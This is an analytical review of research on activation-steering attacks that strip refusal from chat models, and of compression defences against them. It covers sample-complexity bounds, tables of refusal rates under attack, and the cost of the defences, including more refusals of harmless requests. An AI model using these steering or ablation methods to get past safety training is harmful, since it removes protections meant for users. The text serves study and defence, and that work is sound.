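Two results from 2026 settle how many examples robust learning needs in general. The problem had been open since 2019, when Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a class with a VC dimension of only 1 that no learner can robustly learn if its output must belong to the class. They also showed that learners without this restriction can succeed, but the bound they proved on the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension d.

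Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, brought this down to a multiple of d for the case where some rule in the class withstands every permitted alteration. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result and extended it to the case where no rule is perfect. To get a robust error of at most ε when a perfect rule exists, the defender needs a number of examples proportional to

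(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

When no perfect rule exists, the bound has ε² in place of ε and guarantees that the learned rule comes within ε of the best rule in the class. Ordinary learning has the same rates, up to constant factors.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains a robust classifier on every possible subset of the training examples and takes a majority vote. To see why this works, suppose one example is left out and the adversary can then fool the vote on it. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example must be wrong about some altered version of it, while every classifier trained with the example is right about that version. A classifier's errors therefore indicate which examples it wasn't trained on. But a class with VC dimension d can produce far fewer error patterns than there are subsets. Comparing the two counts shows that if each example is left out in turn, the adversary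 can fool the vote on at most 60d of them, however large the training set is.

For linear classifiers on 4,096 coordinates, 60d is about 246,000. An average robust error of 10% would then require about 2.5 million examples, compared with 540,000 for 896 coordinates. The factor of 60 comes from a short proof and is probably much too large, but the number of examples required does grow with D in the worst case. A wider activation space therefore weakens the defender's guarantee here, which seems closer to what the capacity argument requires.

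This result still isn't a theorem about steering attacks. If an attacker can push a harmful activation and a harmless one to the same point, no classifier can be right about both, and a classifier close to the best linear one may still perform poorly. A robust classifier also doesn't change the language model's later layers, and someone who controls the software can ignore the classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that earlier work found robust learning to be harder for particular distributions, and that robustly trained networks often generalise poorly in practice.

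One recent bound does concern a transformer. He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, studied a single-layer model that sees t worked examples of a linear relationship in its prompt and predicts the answer to a new one. They assume normally distributed inputs with d coordinates. The adversary alters the inputs in the prompt by a total length of at most s, and this multiplies part of the complexity bound by

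1 / (1 − √(d/t) − s/√t)

With d = 5 and t = 20, the factor is 2.0 for s = 0 and 2.2 for s = 0.2. The bound holds only when s is less than √t − √d, or 2.24 in this example.

Their bound also contains the square root of a parameter count, which grows roughly in proportion to the width of the model's internal vectors, so the bound gets looser as the width grows. But the experiments used only one width, 1,024, and the adversary changes the prompt, not the activations. The bound concerns how well the model generalises to new tasks, not how many examples an attacker needs.

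### How much steering changes behaviour, and at what cost

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved bounds on steering itself. Their theorems start with a vector that someone already has and describe what happens as its strength α increases. They make three assumptions:

- The change in the final layer's activation has length λα, so it grows in proportion to the steering strength.
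- This change separates the answers that show the desired behaviour from those that don't. Along its direction, every desired answer scores higher than every undesired one by at least a margin Δ.
- On unrelated questions, the change affects the scores of the most likely answers at random.

The first two assumptions give the bound on behaviour. A language model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so raising one answer's score by Δλα relative to another's multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(Δλα). Steering raises every desired answer's score by at least Δλα relative to every undesired one's, so it multiplies the overall odds of a desired answer by at least e^(Δλα).

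Wolf and colleagues state this in terms of B, the probability of a desired answer minus that of an undesired one:

B ≥ tanh( Δλα/2 + arctanh(B₀) )

where B₀ is the value without steering. The main text of the paper omits the factor of one half, but the proof includes it. Suppose a model gives the desired answer 25% of the time, so B₀ is −0.5. With Δλ = 1 and a strength of 2.5, the bound guarantees the desired answer at least 80% of the time. The guaranteed gain is roughly linear at moderate strengths and levels off as B approaches 1.

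The behaviour the theorem calls "desired" can be harmful, so the theorem applies to attacks as much as to safety measures. Wolf and colleagues steered a base version of Llama 2 13B towards harmless answers and its chat version towards harmful ones, and the same curve fitted both.

The bound on helpfulness uses the first and third assumptions. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question without steering, then with steering the probability is at most

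P₀ / ( P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + q²α²/2) )

Here q measures how strongly steering disturbs the scores, and c is a number below 1 that reflects the slack in the proof. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers considered, which gives 80% for ten answers and 50% for four.

This ceiling falls in proportion to α² at small strengths. Because alignment rises linearly, Wolf and colleagues conclude that weak steering improves alignment more than it reduces helpfulness. The theorems alone don't establish that, because helpfulness can fall faster than its ceiling. With c = 0.45 and q = 0.5, values within the ranges they report, the ceiling starts above P₀ and stays there until α reaches about 3.1, so the theorem doesn't show whether steering below that strength reduces helpfulness.

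The evidence that a range of strengths can change behaviour with little loss of accuracy comes from their measurements. On multiple-choice questions in law, medicine and computer science, the average probability of a correct answer peaked near zero strength and fell along a roughly parabolic curve. At a strength of 2.5, behaviour had changed substantially and accuracy had fallen only modestly.

Neither theorem contains D or a number of examples. The second assumption also includes much of what an attacker would have to achieve, since a vector that pushes every desired answer above every undesired one already works. A relaxed version of the theorem allows some exceptions if they have low probability and steering isn't too strong. The number of prompts used to build the vector could affect the result through the margin Δ, but Wolf and colleagues give no formula relating Δ to the sample or the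 model's width.

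## Does the hidden dimension itself make a model easier to attack?

Teo and colleagues predict that steering attacks work better on models with a larger hidden dimension, D. Their experiments allow two tests of this prediction. One compares attacks on models with different D, and the other compares attacks on the same model before and after the researchers compress part of its computation.

### Attacks on four models

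Teo and colleagues attacked four chat models by adding a difference in means and gave each one the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". For the three larger models, they also tried directional ablation and used two more sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

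| Model | D | No attack | Vector added, JailbreakBench | Vector added, AdvBench | Vector added, HarmBench | Direction removed, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 97% | 3% | 14% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 99% | 11% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 3,072 | 92% | 41% | 39% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 896 | not reported | 1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

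When the attack adds a vector, the three larger models fall in the predicted order on JailbreakBench, with the widest refusing least often. Three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six. In the other three columns, contrary to the prediction, Qwen2-7B refuses less often than the wider Llama.

Qwen2-0.5B is a bigger problem for the prediction. It is by far the narrowest of the four models, yet it refused only 1% of requests under attack. If a larger D always meant fewer refusals, the rank correlation between the two would be −1, but across these four models it is +0.2. Qwen2-0.5B may have refused less often even before the attack, which would explain part of its low refusal rate. It may also be less capable of giving harmful answers, since a safety classifier judged 27% of its responses safe, compared with 14% for Llama.

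These models also differ in their developers, training data, safety training and number of layers, so comparing four of them can't show whether the hidden dimension itself makes a model easier to attack. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a comparison of 24 open models in which vulnerability to refusal removal depended on the particular model, not its size.

Comparing models within the same family removes some of these differences. Pham and colleagues attacked several newer models with an established steering method. The method succeeded on 78% of harmful requests in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 (D = 2,048) and 83% in the 3-billion-parameter version (D = 3,072). In Qwen2.5, it succeeded on 87% with 3 billion parameters (D = 2,048) and 86% with 7 billion (D = 3,584). With 100 requests per model, gaps this small could be due to chance.

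### Larger models in the same family

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering got weaker as models grew. They used the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose hidden dimensions are 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192. At each layer in turn, they added or subtracted a refusal vector and measured how the model's answers to multiple-choice questions changed. They then fitted a curve to the largest effect in each model:

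y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. It has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only three models, so its close fit is not evidence of a general law. In all three models, subtracting the vector, which makes the model refuse less, had a larger effect than adding it.

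The decline may have occurred partly because the pushes were too weak for the larger models. Ali and colleagues left stronger pushes to future work. Hao and colleagues varied the strength in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Steering increased the share of target answers at strengths up to about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one, but the peak effect was the same in both. A larger model can look harder to steer at a fixed strength even if its peak is no lower. The larger model has twice the hidden dimension, but it also has almost nine times as many parameters and more than twice as many layers, so another difference between the models could have cancelled out an effect of the hidden dimension.

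The best evidence for the prediction comes from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion. The average increase in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. But the number of steerable concepts levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, although D rises from 2,560 to 4,096 over that range. The concepts were also simple, such as which continent a place is on, and did not include safety behaviours.

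Two other studies tested steering at several model sizes. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) combined steering with prompting to change the summaries written by Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The combination had larger effects on toxicity and readability in larger models, but the paper suggests that better instruction following explains part of the pattern. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering could switch the output language of models from four families, across a roughly tenfold range of sizes. The best layers to steer varied widely between models.

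The results for larger models therefore include weaker steering, stronger steering and no change. None of these studies varied D alone.

### Compressing part of a model

The two defences that Teo and colleagues propose come closer to a controlled test, because they start from the same trained model.

The first defence shortens the query and key vectors in some attention heads. A head computes a query for the token that receives information and a key for each token that might supply it. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much information moves. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 32 heads, whose queries and keys have 128 coordinates. In one head per layer, the defence multiplies the queries and keys by a fixed random matrix that reduces them to 64 coordinates. In Qwen2-7B, the defence applies this projection only in the last eight layers.

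Teo and colleagues then trained the altered model on 256 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The training objective also rewarded predictions close to the original model's.

The second defence inserts a bottleneck after the first layer. One trained matrix compresses each activation from D coordinates to K, and another expands it back to D. For Llama, K is 2,048, half of D. The training data again included harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with the original model's answers.

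As a control, they also trained each model the same way without compressing anything. The table shows how often each version refused harmful requests from JailbreakBench when the attack added a vector. Most figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | No defence | Projection's training only | Projection and training | Bottleneck's training only | Bottleneck and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
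| Llama-2-7B | 3% | 66% | 94% | 55% | 95% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 41% | 37% | 90% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen2-7B | 11% | 14% | 89% | 8% | 23% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 1% | 19% | 54% | not reported | 11% |

In Llama-2-7B, training alone accounted for more than half of the improvement with either defence. In Gemma and Qwen2-7B, training alone barely helped or made things worse, so the projection must have contributed to the improvement. But the projection changes the model's architecture, and it may have helped in ways other than reducing the dimension. Young also describes several defences that preserve refusal through training alone, so compression isn't necessary for resistance to this kind of attack.

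### Is a smaller dimension the cause?

The projection doesn't reduce the dimension in the capacity bound. An attacker records and edits activations in the residual stream, which still has 4,096 coordinates in the defended Llama. Proposition 1 limits complexity to a multiple of √(D/N), so it gives the same limit with or without the projection. If we applied the proposition to the queries instead, the number of coordinates per layer would fall only from 4,096 to 4,032, which would lower the limit by 0.8%.

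The bottleneck reduces the hidden dimension D, but only at one point in the model. Halving D there lowers the complexity limit by 29%, and refusal under attack rises from 3% to 95% in Llama. With the same reduction, refusal in Qwen2-7B rises only from 11% to 23%. The undefended Qwen2-0.5B has a limit 53% lower than the undefended Llama's, yet it refuses almost nothing under attack.

After the bottleneck, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and that output can point in any of the D directions. By the middle of the model, activations may no longer be confined to the 2,048 directions that the bottleneck allows.

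The paper also gives conflicting values for K. The main text lists 2,048 for Llama, 1,536 for Gemma and 1,792 for Qwen2-7B, each half of D. A table of settings in the appendix lists 64, 96 and 64, the same values as for the projection. With a K of 64, Llama's limit would fall by 88% instead of 29%. The larger values are probably correct, because another passage in the appendix describes 2,048 as half the dimension.

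The position of the compression also matters a lot. Teo and colleagues moved the projection to other heads in Llama-2-7B, always with 64 coordinates, and the bottleneck to other layers, always with a K of 2,048. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 31 is the last.

| Projected head | Refusal under attack | Bottleneck after layer | Refusal under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 3 | 91% |
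| 8 | 72% | 10 | 67% |
| 16 | 55% | 15 | 63% |
| 20 | 91% | 20 | 64% |
| 24 | 63% | 25 | 50% |
| 28 | 82% | 30 | 57% |
| 31 | 71% | 31 | 45% |

A formula that depends only on the number of dimensions can't explain these differences. With the projection in head 16 or 24, the model refused no more often than with training alone (66%). Some of the variation between heads may be noise, because the result for training alone varied by about 17 percentage points between runs. The bottleneck shows a more regular pattern, and from layer 25 onwards it did about as well as training alone (55%) or worse.

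Teo and colleagues suggest that a late bottleneck discards richer information and leaves the model fewer layers to adapt. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what the model learns after compression, not on the attacker's hypothesis class. If the bottleneck worked by reducing the capacity of that class, it should work best near the layer where the attacker computes the vector. Ali and colleagues found that refusal steering in Llama 2 was strongest about 40% of the way through the model, around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version. But bottlenecks after layers 10 and 15 worked much less well than one after the first layer.

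Projecting four or eight heads per layer instead of one usually made Llama refuse more harmful requests under attack, but it also made the model's answers less coherent. In this comparison, the answers' perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, was at most 2.8 with one head and reached 12.6 with eight. Teo and colleagues conclude that a model with too many projected heads refuses everything.

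A better test of dimension would vary K while keeping the position and training fixed. It would also include an inserted layer with K equal to D, to show whether the extra trained matrices help without any compression. Teo and colleagues report neither comparison. They also don't vary N, the number of prompts used to compute the attack's vector, although their bound depends on N as much as on D.

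### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The random projection is a fast version of a method based on a 1984 result by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss. Their lemma says that n points can be mapped into m dimensions with little change in the distances between them. For any ε between 0 and 1, some map changes every squared distance by at most a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that m is at least a constant times

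ln(n) / ε²

The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula.

A random matrix usually provides such a map. Suppose its entries are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/m, and let u be the difference between two points. Each coordinate of the projected difference is then normal with mean zero and variance ‖u‖²/m. The squared length of the projection is the sum of m squared coordinates, so it has mean ‖u‖² and standard deviation √(2/m)‖u‖². The standard deviation is about 18% of the mean for 64 dimensions and 3% for 2,048. The chance of a much larger error falls exponentially as m grows, while the number of pairs of points grows only as n², so an m proportional to ln(n) is enough to approximately preserve the distances between all pairs at once.

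Teo and colleagues use the lemma to argue that the projected model should behave much like the original. Dot products can be computed from lengths and distances, so the projection should roughly preserve the dot products of queries and keys.

The same reasoning suggests that harmful and harmless prompts should stay separable after a random projection of their activations. The distance between the class averages and the total variance of each class would barely change, so the SNR would stay about the same.

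One thing does get worse. The projection squeezes the variance from all the original directions into m directions, which increases the spread along the line between the averages and so lowers the discriminability index, d′. If both classes have the same total variance, this squeezing limits d′ after projection to about

√(2m · SNR)

For refusal in Gemma 2 9B, sampling results imply an SNR of about 0.37. With 64 dimensions, this limits d′ to 6.9, which is high enough for a classifier to make almost no mistakes. With an SNR of 0.012, the limit is 1.24, and a classifier would get about a quarter of prompts wrong. Random compression can therefore hide a weak concept, as Teo and colleagues expect, but it should not hide one as clear as refusal is in Gemma 2.

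The projection may instead work by disturbing the model. Projecting a perpendicular query and key to 64 dimensions typically changes their dot product from zero to about plus or minus one eighth of the product of their lengths. An error of this size can redirect a head's attention, and the defended Llama has one projected head in each of its 32 layers.

### The authors' reply

Without an attack, Llama refused 98% of harmful requests with the projection and 100% with the bottleneck. Teo and colleagues use these results to answer the objection that the defended models have no safety direction to find because compression destroyed their safety training. They conclude that the models still represent safety but no longer do so linearly, citing the drop in probe accuracy after compression.

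*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* found that separation correlates with steerability across model families, which supports the general idea. But the additional training may have caused the drop in probe accuracy, rather than the compression. Probe accuracy also doesn't explain why the projection worked better than the bottleneck. In Qwen2-7B, accuracy fell only slightly with either defence, yet under attack the model refused 89% of harmful requests with the projection and 23% with the bottleneck.

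### What the defences cost

The projection severely damaged the models' performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original | Training only | Projection | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.26 | 22.06 | 1.90 | 21.08 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 50.64 | 39.80 | 14.78 | 45.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | 82.03 | 81.50 | 27.67 | 27.82 |

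The projection also reduced Llama's scores for writing database queries and summarising conversations. The bottleneck preserved most of Llama's and Gemma's abilities, but it greatly reduced Qwen2-7B's and gave that model little protection.

Models with the projection also refused more harmless requests when nobody was attacking them: 28% for Llama, 25% for Gemma and 12% for Qwen2-7B, compared with at most 1% for the original models. Some of their resistance to attack may come from this general tendency to refuse. Llama with the bottleneck refused no harmless requests without an attack, so this tendency can't explain the bottleneck's success in that model.

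The attack can also push a model towards refusing harmless requests. Under this attack, the original Llama refused all of them, the version with the projection refused 63%, and the version with the bottleneck refused 30%. So in Llama, the bottleneck weakened the vector's effect in both directions.

Refusal phrases can be a misleading measure of safety. With the bottleneck, Gemma refused 73% of AdvBench requests after directional ablation, but a safety classifier judged only 24% of its responses safe, about the same as the 23% for the undefended model.

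Neither defence helped against an attack that searches for text to add to the prompt. The attack succeeded 42% of the time on the original Llama, 53% with the projection and 43% with the bottleneck. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that their defences target linear attacks and may not protect against other kinds.

### Counting dimensions without capacity

Another argument that wider models are easier to attack doesn't use learning theory. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) starts from the fact that an attacker who can edit an activation controls more numbers when D is larger. Its theory compares the amount of information the attacker controls with the amount needed to determine the output.

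In Fort's experiments, the attacker edits the activations of the first a tokens, just after the model converts them to vectors. An optimiser adjusts these edits until the model produces one exact continuation. Both the prompt and the continuation consist of random tokens. If t_max is the longest continuation that the attacker can force half the time, then

t_max = κa

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that the attacker controls for each edited token. An activation with D coordinates, stored with p bits each, gives the attacker Dp bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂ V bits. If it takes χ bits of input to control one bit of output, then

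κ = Dp / (χ log₂ V)

With 16 bits per coordinate and about 50,000 possible tokens, κ is roughly D/χ. The theory therefore predicts that κ grows in proportion to D as long as χ stays constant. Fort measured κ in eight small models:

| Model | Parameters | D | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
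| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

In a power law fitted to the five Pythia models, κ grows in proportion to D, with an exponent of 1.0, as predicted. But width isn't the only thing that matters. κ decreases from the second-widest Pythia model to the widest, and it varies threefold among the three models with a D of 2,048. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same design but different training data, and their multipliers differ by a factor of 1.8.

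Fort also restricted the attacker to editing a random fraction f of the coordinates. The longest continuation shrank in proportion to f, so that t_max = κfa. This tests the effect of dimension more cleanly than either defence does, but it limits the attacker's access and leaves the model's own representation unchanged.

The law doesn't carry over easily to refusal. Forcing a long, exact text takes a lot of information, but a choice between refusing and answering is only one bit. Even at the highest measured χ, 49 bits of input (about three coordinates) would be enough. A steering vector has to work on many prompts at once, which takes more coordinates. Fort tested edits that had to work on up to eight texts and found that the continuations became shorter in proportion to the number of texts. If that pattern continued, reversing 100 separate refusals would take about 300 coordinates. Even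 Qwen2-0.5B has 896, so on this theory its small D would not protect it.

### Steering in a larger random space

Pham and colleagues used random projection in the opposite direction. Their method expands an activation x into m coordinates, steers it there and converts it back:

x → A⁺ s⁻¹( s(Ax) + αd )

A is a random matrix with m rows and D columns, and A⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which undoes the expansion. The function s shrinks negative coordinates, and d is the difference in means in the larger space.

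Without the bend, d would equal Av, where v is the ordinary difference in means, and the formula would reduce to x + αv. Expanding the activations would then have no effect on the attack, however large m was. The bend adds information about other differences between the two classes, such as how much their activations vary.

The improvement over the established method was modest. With m set to 8,192, the success rate on harmful requests rose from 84% to 90% in Gemma 2 9B and from 83% to 84% in Llama 3.2 3B.

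Pham and colleagues also varied m while steering Gemma 2 9B towards or away from hallucination. Without steering, the model gave the hallucinating answer an average probability of 0.29.

| m | Lowest probability when steering away | Highest probability when steering towards |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 8,192 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 16,384 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 32,768 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 65,536 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
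| 131,072 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Control was best at 8,192 coordinates and much weaker from 32,768 upwards. Pham and colleagues suggest that very large spaces introduce irrelevant directions. The model's own D stayed the same, so this experiment can't show whether wider models are easier to attack. It also covers only one behaviour in one model, and it used a bend so sharp that the same setting produced garbled text in their tests with harmful requests.
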